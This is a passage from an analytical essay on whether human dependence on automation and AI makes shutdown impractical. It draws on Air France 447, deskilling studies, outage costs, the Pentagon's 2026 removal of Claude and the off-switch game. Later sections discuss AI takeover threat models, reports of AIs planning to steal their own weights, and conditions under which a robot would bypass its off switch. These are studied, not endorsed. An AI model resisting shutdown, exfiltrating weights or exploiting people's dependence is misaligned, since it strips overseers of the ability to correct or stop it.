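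| 2:10:36 | The left-hand speed display is correct again, at 223 knots. | The older copilot has asked several times for a descent. The younger lowers the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts again and continues for 54 seconds. | The younger copilot applies full thrust and pulls the nose up. The older one is calling the captain. |
| 2:11:37 | The aircraft has peaked at about 38,000 feet and is falling. | The older copilot takes the controls. The younger takes them back almost at once without saying so. |
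| 2:11:42 | The aircraft is soon falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. The speed readings become invalid and the stall warning stops. | The captain returns. |
| About 2:12:17 | The speed readings become valid and the stall warning starts again. | The younger copilot has lowered the nose. |
| 2:14:28 | The recordings end. | Nobody has mentioned a stall. |

When the copilots took over from the autopilot, the aircraft was flying level and needed only gentle corrections, mainly to keep its wings level. But they also had to work out why the autopilot had disconnected, with very little time to do it. The second stall warning began 46 seconds after the disconnection. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

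The crew lacked some essential information. The flight computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but the messages on the screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. The flight director disappeared and came back, at times showing a command to raise the nose. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds. Worst of all, the stall warning went silent when the measured speed dropped below 60 knots, because the system then treated its data as invalid. When the younger copilot finally lowered the nose, as he should have, the warning started again, which may have made him think he was making matters worse.

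Other failures were of skill. The younger copilot's first movements were much too large for the thin air at high altitude, and he kept the nose up long after the initial shock. Pilots learn in their first few hours of training that the standard response to a stall is to lower the nose. Neither copilot called for the procedure for unreliable airspeed. They did not tell each other what they were trying to do, and neither could easily see how the other was moving his control stick.

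The crew were not unusually bad. The BEA studied earlier cases in which airliners lost their speed readings and found that almost all the crews who heard a stall warning thought it was irrelevant. In Casner and colleagues' simulator, 14 of 16 pilots lowered the nose at the first warning, but they were far more experienced and knew they were in an experiment.

Deskilling is only part of the explanation, since these pilots had never had much chance to learn the skills they needed. They had practised stalls at low altitude, in exercises where they expected one, and airline crews did not fly by hand at cruising height. All three had practised handling the loss of speed readings in a simulator within the previous year or so, but the copilots' exercise did not include the many messages they received over the Atlantic. Bainbridge had warned that a simulator cannot prepare people for faults its designers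 have not foreseen.

AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the BEA's list of causes, which begins with the inconsistent speed readings, followed by "inappropriate control inputs". DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies of corporate manslaughter on 21 May 2026, reversing a 2023 acquittal. Both said they would appeal. The aviation magazine Airways reports that the court pointed to known problems with icing and to inadequate pilot training. If people are to be the fallback, somebody has to pay to keep them ready, and the pilots could not arrange that themselves.

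### Trainees who never learn

Bainbridge noticed that the first automated plants depended on skills their operators had acquired by running plants manually, which later operators would not have. The Polish doctors had likewise learned their work long before they had AI. Trainees who start with AI may never become as skilled as their older colleagues were before their skills declined.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 52 programmers were given two short tasks using Trio, a programming library that was new to them. Half of them, chosen at random, could consult a chatbot that could write the complete answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The chatbot group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points. (The paper gives the gap as 17 percent, which doesn't match those points.) The chatbot group finished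 the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, but this could have been chance.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill people most need to supervise code written by a machine. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them unaided, so they probably learned more about them.

How much people understood seemed to depend heavily on how they used the chatbot. The four who left all the coding to it finished in 19.5 minutes and scored 39 percent. The seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65 percent. But people chose their own approach, and the better programmers may have preferred to write their own code, which could explain some of the gap in scores.

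The tasks took at most 35 minutes, and the quiz followed immediately. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, acknowledges that the experiment can't show whether the difference would last. More than half of the participants had coded for at least seven years, so they were new to Trio but not to programming. In a trial run before the main experiment, about 35 percent of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a stricter warning.

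Later research also suggests that how people use AI affects how well they later work without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. They asked for more help when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse than the others once the AI was gone. Since participants chose whether to ask, some of the difference may come from existing differences between them rather than from using AI.

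Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Some may use AI to practise better and others to avoid practising, yet both can submit the same program. Yao linked the users to the entry lists of two international competitions that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. The results suggest that the qualifying rounds select people who learn with AI over those who let it do the work. So AI does not have to prevent people from learning, but an employer who looks only at finished work may not notice who has learned.

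An employer may also stop hiring the people who would have learned the skill. If software does the simple work that a law firm used to give its trainees, the firm can save money by hiring fewer of them. This won't cause problems for years, because the firm's experienced lawyers can still check the software. When those lawyers retire, the firm will find few people to replace them, and its competitors may have hired fewer trainees too.

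Written procedures are a poor substitute for experienced workers who leave. Bainbridge argued that instructions can't cover every possibility, so operators have to fill the gaps with their own knowledge. The makers of American nuclear weapons stopped producing Fogbank, a secret material used in some warheads, around 1990. When they needed more in the 2000s, they had few records, and almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left. Engineers built a new plant and followed the old method as well as they could, but the product was faulty. The original ingredients had contained an impurity that the material needed, and the new plant was removing it. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have written that down. No machine had replaced these workers, but an organisation that automates a task can lose its experts in the same way.

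### When a lost skill matters

People often lose skills without much harm. Many adults are slow at long division because they have used calculators since school. If a shopkeeper's calculator breaks, her own arithmetic hardly matters because she can use her phone, a cheap fallback that works independently of the calculator.

Losing a skill matters when people have to take over because the backup machines have failed too and the work can't stop for a repair. On Flight 447, a second autopilot could not help because it needed the same speed readings as the first, and the pilots could not stop in mid-air. A shopkeeper who can no longer do mental arithmetic would be in a similar position only if every calculator failed at once and she could not close the shop. Most skills that people have handed over to machines are not needed in such conditions, so the loss of mental arithmetic is a poor guide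 to what happens when people lose the skills that are.

A better objection is that a machine may do enough good to outweigh the loss of skill. Flying became much safer as airlines automated their cockpits, though automation was only one of the reasons. Suppose that AI raises the adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies by 8.1 percentage points, the average in the trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, and that using it lowers the rate without AI by the full 6 points they found. A clinic that started at 28.4 percent would then reach 36.5 percent with AI and 22.4 percent without it. Its overall detection rate would rise as long as it used AI in more than about 43 percent of its examinations.

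But the loss from switching the AI off would have grown as well. When the clinic first got AI, switching it off would have lowered the rate by 8.1 points, back to 28.4 percent. Now it would lower the rate by 14.1 points. A manager who looked only at the clinic's average results would see an improvement and might not notice that the clinic had become more dependent on AI. The real numbers may be quite different, since Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the trials exaggerate the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors who have already grown used to it.

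### How quickly skills return

If people could recover a lost skill quickly, step 3 would be much less worrying. Neither Casner and colleagues nor Budzyń and colleagues retested people after a period of practice, so we can't learn from their studies how long recovery takes. Older research on memory is encouraging. In 1885 the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus reported that he relearned lists of meaningless syllables faster than he had first learned them, and that after a month he still needed about a fifth less time. Flying an airliner is very different from reciting syllables, but people who once had a skill can probably relearn it faster than beginners can learn it.

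The careers of the two copilots on Air France Flight 447 suggest how large that advantage can be, at least on paper. The younger one got his private pilot's licence in 2000 and first flew an airliner for the company in 2004. The older one had not landed an A330 for more than two months before the trip to Rio, and he met the airline's requirement for recent experience by flying the outward journey. That flight renewed his qualification but gave him no practice at recovering from a stall, because ordinary flights don't include any.

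People also have to recover the skill fast enough for the task. A doctor whose attention has slipped could perhaps regain it over a few weeks of working without AI, while colleagues double-check her examinations. A pilot who needs an hour in a simulator to become competent again can't do that during a four-minute emergency. People therefore have to practice before the emergency, while the machine is still working and practice seems least necessary.

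An organisation can recover a skill more easily if somebody else has kept it. The United States Naval Academy stopped teaching its students to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation seemed to have made the skill obsolete. It started again in 2015 because of worries that an enemy could disrupt the satellites. Merchant navies had never stopped teaching it, so the academy could draw on teachers as well as textbooks. The engineers who wanted to make Fogbank had hardly anyone left to ask and spent years rediscovering what their predecessors had done.

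## What it costs to stop a system that others rely on

A pharmacist who can't work out a dose without software does no harm if she can phone a colleague who can, or if the patient can wait. Step 4 of the argument, that stopping the machines would do more harm than people will accept, therefore depends on how long people can wait and what alternatives they have as much as on their skill.

### Measuring the cost

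Four quantities largely determine how much people lose when a system they rely on is stopped. The *loss per hour* is their total loss for each hour that nobody does the work. The *tolerable outage* is how long the work can stop before serious harm begins. The *takeover time* is how long it takes to get the fallback ready, during which nobody does the work. The *availability of a substitute* is the share of the work that the fallback, or another machine, can do after that.

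Suppose the loss per hour is h, the takeover time is T hours and the substitute can do a share s of the work. If the system stays off for D hours, and D is longer than T, the ordinary losses are

C = h·T + (1 − s)·h·(D − T).

The first term covers the hours when nobody does the work, and the second covers the part of the work that the substitute can't do afterwards. If T is longer than the tolerable outage, there is also serious harm.

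A hypothetical hospital laboratory uses software to decide which blood samples to test first and to send the results to the wards. Stopping the software costs £2,000 an hour until staff set up a paper system, which takes three hours. They can then do 80 percent of the work, so the cost falls to £400 an hour and a 24-hour stop costs £14,400. If the staff are out of practice and need six hours to set up the paper system, the stop costs £19,200, a third more. These figures leave out harm to patients. If patients start to come to harm after four hours without results, a three-hour setup leaves an hour to spare, but a six-hour setup is two hours too late.

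Over a whole year without the software, the three hours that practised staff need to take over would still cost £6,000, but the fifth of the work left undone would cost about £3.5 million. Takeover time therefore matters most to a hospital that fears a sudden failure, while a hospital that may have to give up the software for good has more reason to worry about how much of the work the substitute can do.

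Stopping a system is also more disruptive when many users stop at once. A hospital whose laboratory is down can send its samples to another laboratory, unless that one runs the same software and has stopped too.

### An aircraft with no safe state in the air

A *safe state* is a condition in which people can leave a system switched off without causing harm. A parked car is in a safe state, and so is a lift that has stopped at a floor with its doors open. The Grumman X-29, an experimental American jet that first flew in 1984, had no safe state in the air. It was so unstable that if its nose rose slightly, the nose would keep rising ever faster. Computers prevented this by adjusting the control surfaces up to 40 times a second. If all the computers had stopped, the aircraft would have gone out of control before the pilot could react, and probably would have broken up.

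The X-29 aircraft could fly without its flight computers for only a fraction of a second, and no training could have made a pilot take over that quickly. The engineers therefore needed a backup as fast as the computers themselves. They installed three digital flight computers that checked one another, and three simpler analogue ones in case the digital ones failed. The two X-29s flew hundreds of times, and neither crashed.

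The pilot's life depended on computers that nobody could switch off in flight, but he gave up little control to them. He chose where to fly, and they kept the aircraft steady enough for him to steer. After an hour or so he landed, and then anyone could switch them off. A power grid or an emergency department has no such safe stopping point, so people have to keep the work going while they change the machine that does it.

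### Outages as unplanned tests

An accidental outage is a rough version of Langdon Winner's disconnection test, in places such as hospitals where nobody would run one on purpose. Because an outage comes without warning, its first hours are usually more disruptive than those of a planned stop. But people expect the system to come back, so they postpone work instead of finding another way to do it. A few bad days are therefore weak evidence of how disruptive it would be to give up the system for good.

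On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent out a faulty update to its software that protects Windows computers from attack. Machines that installed it crashed, and many crashed again every time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million machines, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that couldn't start were unable to download a correction, so technicians had to repair many by hand.

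Airlines worldwide cancelled more than 5,000 flights that day. American Airlines was almost back to normal by the next day, but Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and estimated its losses at about $500 million, or roughly $4 million an hour. Delta's worst problem was the software that matches crews to aircraft. After the computers restarted, the software could not keep up with the backlog of changes, and nobody could match crews by hand fast enough for an airline of that size. This part of the incident came closest to Kaczynski's scenario, because people had the legal right to make the decisions they needed but were unable to make them.

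*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* measured the outage's effect on American hospitals by checking from outside whether their online services still responded. Of 2,232 hospitals with data, 759 (34 percent) had a detectable disruption. Of the services whose recovery the researchers timed, 58.1 percent were back within six hours and 7.8 percent were out for more than 48 hours.

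A six-hour outage might be harmless for a service that books appointments but dangerous for one that shows medical images to a surgeon. The researchers looked into what the disrupted services did, but a scan of the internet can't show whether nurses had paper forms ready or whether a patient came to harm. It also misses failures inside a hospital that can't be seen from outside. The study is therefore good evidence of how long services were down, but much weaker evidence of whether hospitals exceeded their tolerable outage.

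Cyberattacks disrupt hospitals for longer. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a commentary on the CrowdStrike incident, puts the average downtime after a successful attack at more than 24 days and the average cost at $10 million. That is about $17,000 an hour, though some of the money presumably goes on repairs. Hospitals mostly stay open by working on paper and sending some patients elsewhere, but patients can still die because of the delays. Criminals who lock a hospital's files and demand a ransom are relying on step 4, since they expect the hospital to pay rather than go without its systems for a long time.

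Modern AI systems have had outages too. On 10 June 2025, a routine update cut many of OpenAI's servers off from their network, and ChatGPT users got errors for much of the day. At the worst point, about a third of requests failed. ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users, but most of them could wait or open another chatbot, and no serious harm was publicly reported. But on 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, made both ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for several hours, so neither could serve as a fallback for the other.

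Most office work would still lose little in such an outage. Based on Bick, Blandin and Deming's estimate of the time that generative AI saves, the average American worker would have lost about 53 minutes in a 40-hour week if every such tool had gone down early in 2026. That average includes many people who don't use AI at all, as well as people such as engineers who supervise coding agents all day, who would have lost most of their output. The 53-minute figure also assumes that people can still do the work unaided at their old speed.

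### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

In 2026, during a war with Iran, the American government ordered its armed forces to remove Claude. This is the only large case so far of a government ordering the removal of a leading AI model. Unlike an outage, which ends when engineers fix the fault, the removal required the government to decide whether the loss was worth bearing.

Claude had spread through the military quickly. According to a Reuters report in Air Force Times, Anthropic announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and Claude became the first AI model approved to run on classified military networks. Staff used it to search large datasets and write software. It was also part of the data company Palantir's Maven Smart System, a platform the military uses to analyse intelligence and select targets.

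Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the terms of use for Claude. Anthropic said it would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement. The Pentagon said it must be free to use the software for all lawful purposes, without further limits from a private company.

The Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic helped turn their disagreement into a break. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, reports the account of Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. After American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader, in January, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the forces had used Claude in the raid. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael took it as a possible threat to the military's access. He worried that the software might refuse a request or fail during the next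 operation, and he told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. He said Pentagon leaders were shocked to find themselves "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

Officials expected that it would be hard to stop using Anthropic's models. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* quotes one who thought it would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle", and another who said that rival models "are just behind" for specialised government work. On 27 February, President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that he was labelling the company a *supply-chain risk*, which bars contractors from using its products in military work. According to WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*, he also said in that announcement that Anthropic would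 keep providing its services to the department. Reuters dates the formal designation to 3 March. Fortune (2026) reports that two days later the Pentagon said it had notified the company and that the label took effect immediately.

The Pentagon called Anthropic a danger to national security while using its model to help find targets in Iran. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month even to start moving the operations in Iran to other models, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). This is the best evidence for step 4 in the case. The people with the authority to stop the system had publicly called its maker a risk, but they kept it running because stopping at once would have been too disruptive.

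Many users did not want to stop. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building automated tasks with Claude. Developers would lose the AI agents they had made to sift through data. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, betting that the two sides would settle before the deadline. An official said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this", and that some had gone back to searching data by hand in Microsoft Excel. People could evidently still do some of the work without AI, at least slowly.

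New software also needed approval. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing military system could take 12 to 18 months. Parts of Maven also needed rebuilding, because Palantir had used Anthropic's programming tool to create many of Maven's prompts and automated tasks.

By 10 September, about when the six months ran out, Michael said that about 90 percent of the work had moved. He said that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also reports Michael's view that some Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, much faster. In March, one contractor had complained that Grok gave inconsistent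 answers to the same question. Both accounts may be right, since the companies had released new models in between.

The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. The department had planned to finish by the end of August but ran late because Claude was part of so many systems, according to the BBC account relayed by the Korean journalist 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. Officials described an easier change, and one of them, Michael, said the move had "been great". On 11 October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on television that the military had already replaced Claude, with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

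The official version deserves some doubt. Michael had pushed for the break, and Palantir benefits if customers believe they can change models easily. But the users who predicted trouble had also built their work around Claude, and they spoke early in the process. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, wrote in late October that it was still unclear whether the military had found an adequate replacement, though they relied partly on reports from March. Nobody has published figures on how quickly or how well analysts worked before and after the change, so outsiders can't check the claim that it had no operational impact.

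Removing Claude took a little over seven months from Trump's order, about five weeks longer than he had allowed but well short of the year or more that Saunders expected. It probably went faster than Saunders expected because the replacements already existed and because the Pentagon can speed up its own approvals when its leaders want to. Seven months is fast for a wartime change that nobody had prepared for, but it would have been far too slow if Claude had suddenly become dangerous and the operations in Iran could not have waited.

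### A new supplier, the same dependence

The Pentagon never tried to go without AI. Scientific American reports that OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then faced a backlash and added limits on surveillance like those Anthropic had wanted. The Pentagon changed suppliers but may not have escaped the kind of restriction that had caused the dispute.

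Michael mainly concluded that the department should never have relied on a single model. He told Vincent and other reporters that relying on one would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because the leading model changes so often. By October, according to Sankar, the department was using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models, which users can run on their own computers.

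Ordinary staff were gaining more AI at the same time. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that the Pentagon added two models on 31 August to GenAI.mil, a portal for the whole department. One official told her that he would no longer see staff about work they hadn't run through AI at least once. Another said that work that took him four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with Claude. He mainly complained that the portal did not let him build agents or connect AI to his inbox, so he wanted more AI at work, whoever supplied it.

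An organisation can lose far less by replacing an AI supplier than by giving up AI altogether. Suppose a rival model can do 90 percent of what Claude did, while staff with spreadsheets can do 20 percent. Once the rival is running, removing Claude loses a tenth of the value of the work, while removing all AI loses four-fifths. As rival models improve, the loss from removing Claude falls towards zero. The loss from removing all AI rises if staff get out of practice or if the military takes on work that only AI can do in time. An organisation can therefore become less dependent on each supplier while becoming more dependent on AI.

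Kaczynski's claim about one-way progress allowed for one system replacing another. The removal of Claude is good evidence that a government can drop a particular AI model, even one its users prefer, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a government could stop using AI altogether.

Sankar said that carrying out 1,000 strikes in one day once took 50 people two weeks of planning, and that one person can now do the planning in four hours. His company sells the software, so he has reason to choose a flattering comparison. But if he is right, a military that gave up the software and still wanted to carry out 1,000 strikes every day would need 700 planners, in 14 teams working in rotation. It could train them or strike less often. Commanders who had built a campaign around the faster pace would probably resist both, much as Butler's England could not return to a food supply that had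 fed half as many people.

The platform may also be harder to replace than the models on it. Toh and Mullins write that Google was the main partner in Project Maven, the programme that produced the system, until it withdrew in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested. Palantir took over the work. It now owns the platform, which taxpayers paid to develop, and licenses it to the military. The project continued after both Google's departure and Claude's removal. Sankar said that the ability to switch models had driven Palantir's commercial growth, and that ability also makes it easier for customers to accept losing any one model. Losing Palantir would be harder for the military, because its data and routines are in Palantir's platform.

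Anthropic was also easier for the Pentagon to replace because its rivals did not share the fault the Pentagon objected to. If researchers discovered a dangerous flaw in the way every developer trains its models, the government could not avoid it by switching developers. Its staff would have to fall back on Excel, and the government would lose almost as much as if it went without AI.

In September, a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. Seventeen former officials have asked the court to reconsider, according to an October report by Vincent. The majority's fear is closer to Forster's story than to Kaczynski's passage, because it concerns a machine that stops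 when people need it. Dependence makes both fears reasonable, since an army that can't work without a model can't safely switch it off or let anyone else do so.

### Reasons people leave a machine running

The Pentagon's users gave many reasons for keeping Claude, and not all of them were about how losing it would harm the military. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) offer a way to sort such reasons in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They apply to AI a safety engineering method that treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits, even if every part works as designed. In one of their scenarios, people recognise that they should take an AI system offline or restrict it, but are unwilling to. Barrett and colleagues describe economic, operational, political and psychological forms of this unwillingness. They derived these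 by reasoning about how control can fail, and do not estimate how common each one is.

Economic unwillingness comes from the revenue or competitive advantage that an organisation would lose by stopping a system. Palantir had to pay to rebuild parts of Maven, which gave it a reason to keep Claude. But its defence contracts were potentially worth more than $1 billion, so it had a much stronger reason to obey. A government can often overcome economic unwillingness by making it more expensive to continue than to stop.

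Operational unwillingness arises when stopping a system would disrupt services that people need. The continued use of Claude in Iran is a clear case, and so is a hospital that keeps faulty software because it has no other way to see patients' records. Money alone can't solve this quickly, because however much a government offered the hospital, the staff would still need time to set up a replacement.

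Dependence is political when powerful people who have invested in AI resist limits that would reduce their returns. In the Pentagon's case, by contrast, the president and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted Claude gone, and the people who wanted to keep it were mostly staff and contractors. This probably explains much of why the removal succeeded. If Hegseth's programme had depended on Claude and a junior analyst had found a dangerous flaw in it, the same technical obstacles might have seemed like conclusive reasons to keep using it.

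Some decision-makers are psychologically unwilling to stop a project because they have put so much money and reputation into it that they are slow to admit its problems. Some of the Pentagon's reluctant users may have felt something similar. One contractor said the department's IT staff hated the order because they had "finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". A new manager with no stake in the project might find it much easier to stop the system.

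Kaczynski's argument depends on the operational kind. In the other three, somebody profits from leaving the machine on or would be embarrassed by turning it off, and other people can overrule or replace them. In practice the kinds are hard to tell apart, because a manager who wants to protect her budget will naturally say that a shutdown would endanger the public, and she may believe it. People could then keep a harmful machine running for years because they overestimated the danger of stopping it.

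People who depend on a system know it best, but they also have reasons to exaggerate the harm of losing it. The four quantities provide a partial check on their claims. A manager who says that stopping the system would be disastrous should be able to explain how soon serious harm would begin and why the fallback could not start before then. At the Pentagon, early warnings suggested that certification alone might take more than a year, but the department finished in seven months.

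### Would it be suicide?

Kaczynski wrote that turning the machines off would amount to suicide. The table gives rough values of the four quantities for four systems.

| System | Loss while it is off | Tolerable outage | Takeover time | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-29 flight computers, in the air | The aircraft and probably the pilot | A fraction of a second | No pilot could take over | Backup computers |
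| Delta's crew software, July 2024 | About $4 million an hour | Perhaps a few hours | Several days | Staff working by hand, far too slowly |
| ChatGPT, June 2025 | Delayed work for most users | Hours or days for most uses | Minutes | Other chatbots, or people |
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | Slower analysis and planning in a war | Unknown, probably short in Iran | About seven months | Other models, or Excel for some tasks |

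Only the X-29's computers would have killed someone almost immediately if they had stopped, and they used conventional control programs. Switching off any AI system in use today would not literally be "suicide." If every AI system stopped tonight, banks would have to catch fraud with simpler rules, and they would miss more of it or block more honest customers. Driverless taxis would strand their passengers. Programmers would be left with code that no person had read. Some people would probably die, for instance in hospitals that had come to rely on AI to decide which scans doctors should read first. But most people would still have food, water, electricity and wages.

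Step 4 does not require a shutdown to be suicidal, however. For seven months the Pentagon's leaders apparently expected a sudden stop to do more harm than leaving Claude on, although no lives outside the war depended on Claude. People reach that judgment more easily when a machine's faults are small or hard to see, because even modest harm from a shutdown then outweighs them.

The word fits computers in general much better. Power companies, food distributors, water works and banks all depend on computers, and shutting those computers down permanently would probably kill a great many people. But for now, most of the programs involved follow rules that people wrote and can inspect, so they make few decisions that people can't understand. Society could still survive without the AI models that do make such decisions.

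Kaczynski's scenario requires both features in the same machines, which could happen in at least two ways. Companies could let AI run the power grid and the food supply directly, which regulators and engineers would notice. Or they could keep their ordinary control software but let AI write and repair it, as the OpenAI team did with its million lines of code. The grid would still run on fixed rules, and an engineer could switch off the AI without causing an outage. The problem would appear only at the next fault, when nobody on the staff knew how to fix the program.

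## Whether people who cannot afford to stop a machine still control it

Electricity is an obvious counterexample to step 5 of the argument, which says that machines people depend on too heavily to stop are in effective control. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the American government briefly considered cutting off the country's power for two minutes in his honour. Critics replied that this would waste tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and President Hoover led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights instead. Duncan Sabien tells the story in *Takeover Not Required* (2025), an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to show how hard it is to switch off something people depend on. The story illustrates that difficulty well, but electricity did not control anyone in 1931, just as a tractor does not control a farmer who can't do without it.

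People's dependence on a machine therefore doesn't show that it controls them unless it also makes choices that can differ from what they want. An AI that runs a power grid could meet this condition. In a shortage, it would have to decide which districts lose power, and it might keep power on for the factories that pay most when residents would rather keep it on in their homes.

People seldom correct a machine by stopping it. If residents notice that the program running their power grid favours factories, they can have engineers change its priorities while the grid keeps running, so the harm a blackout would do doesn't prevent the correction. Dependence matters only when people can't correct the machine while it runs and can't replace it, because their only remedy is then to stop it, which would do too much harm.

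### Who gains the control that people lose

Some writers think dependence gives the machine leverage, much as a company's only supplier has leverage over it. Sabien expects firms and governments to hand their infrastructure to the most capable AI because it works, so an AI with dangerous goals would not need to seize anything.

Sabien imagines a hospital that saves 100 lives a week, brings in AI, and then saves 200. Anyone who later proposes removing the AI is proposing to let 100 more patients die every week, even though saving 100 had once seemed acceptable. He expects each new generation of AI to make unplugging look worse.

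The hospital's numbers also show how far a machine could go wrong before people would remove it. If the AI began to neglect some patients, the number of lives saved each week could fall by 100, from 200 to 100, before the hospital would do better without it. If the doctors were out of practice and could save only 80 on their own, the number could fall by 120. But if a rival program could save 190, the hospital should replace the AI after a fall of little more than 10. Sabien himself observes that most organisations readily move to a better model and that AI makes switching cheaper, which weakens the case that any particular machine will have much leverage.

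A machine that can go wrong without being switched off does not necessarily have leverage over people. A supplier has leverage because it can threaten to stop deliveries unless the customer pays more. To have similar leverage, a machine would need aims of its own and the ability to make its service depend on how people treat it. Sabien believes future systems will develop such aims, but he does not include the argument for this in his essay. An AI that neglected rural patients because of faulty records could go badly wrong without being switched off, but it would not be using people's dependence on it to get anything.

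The hospital in that case would have lost a veto without anyone else gaining one. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People can lose that ability without any AI acquiring it. One of the paper's examples is a court that can't do its job because it is swamped with AI-generated fake evidence, even though no machine has taken the job over. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) applies the same idea to dependence, saying that an organisation with no workable alternative to a system can lose effective control of it while keeping formal control.

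Control may also pass to the machine's owners, as in Kaczynski's scenario of a ruling elite. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that the most powerful AIs run in corporate data centres and that "it's hard to get companies to turn off their revenue streams". Chin and colleagues add that one group can have control in a situation where another has lost it. When the Pentagon depended on Claude, for example, Anthropic, not Claude, set the conditions of use. An owner could also raise prices once customers had no way to leave.

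Owners gain control only if they can direct the machine. A power company that didn't know why its program cut off one district instead of another could not easily use the program to favour its friends. It would still own the grid and collect the payments, but, like its customers, it would have lost its veto over the program.

The ownership view fits the evidence best now, because a company or an agency has set the terms in nearly every known case of dependence on AI. As owners understand their machines less, the veto view will fit more cases. The leverage view would apply if a machine exploited people's dependence to get something, but nobody has yet reported this outside a test. Some evidence hints that machines could have the necessary aims. According to *Can we just pull the plug?*, companies have repeatedly observed AIs planning to steal their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained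 model, and have explained each incident away. Those AIs were trying to escape, though, rather than bargain with people who needed them.

Step 5 is therefore stronger than the argument supports. People lose effective control if they depend on a machine whose choices can diverge, but that dependence alone does not give the machine effective control.

### The off-switch game

If people rely on a machine too much to switch it off, how much they lose depends on how useful the off switch was. In a 1951 radio talk, the mathematician Alan Turing imagined keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when a machine would let people switch it off.

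The game has two players, a person and a robot. The robot is considering a plan that is worth U to the person, where U may be positive or negative. The person knows U. The robot wants whatever is best for her, but has only a rough idea of what U is. It moves first and has three options:

- It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the off switch, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
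- It can propose the plan and wait. The person then either lets it go ahead, for U, or switches it off, for 0.

A person who judges perfectly will allow the plan when U is positive and stop it when U is negative. If the robot waits for that decision, it gets all the good outcomes and replaces every bad one with zero. On average, waiting is never worse than acting or switching itself off, and it is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U. The robot leaves the switch alone because the person's decision provides information about U that the robot lacks.

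*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) repeats an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, a robot, can book an expensive hotel for Alice or ask her first. As far as Rob knows, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice will agree with probability 0.6, and the booking will then be worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

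The advantage of asking shrinks as Rob becomes more confident. If the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. The gain is only 0.5, so a small imperfection can reverse the result. Neth considers the case where Rob sometimes mishears "yes" as "no", or the reverse. With these numbers, Rob would do better to book without asking if he misheard Alice more than about 1.2 percent of the time.

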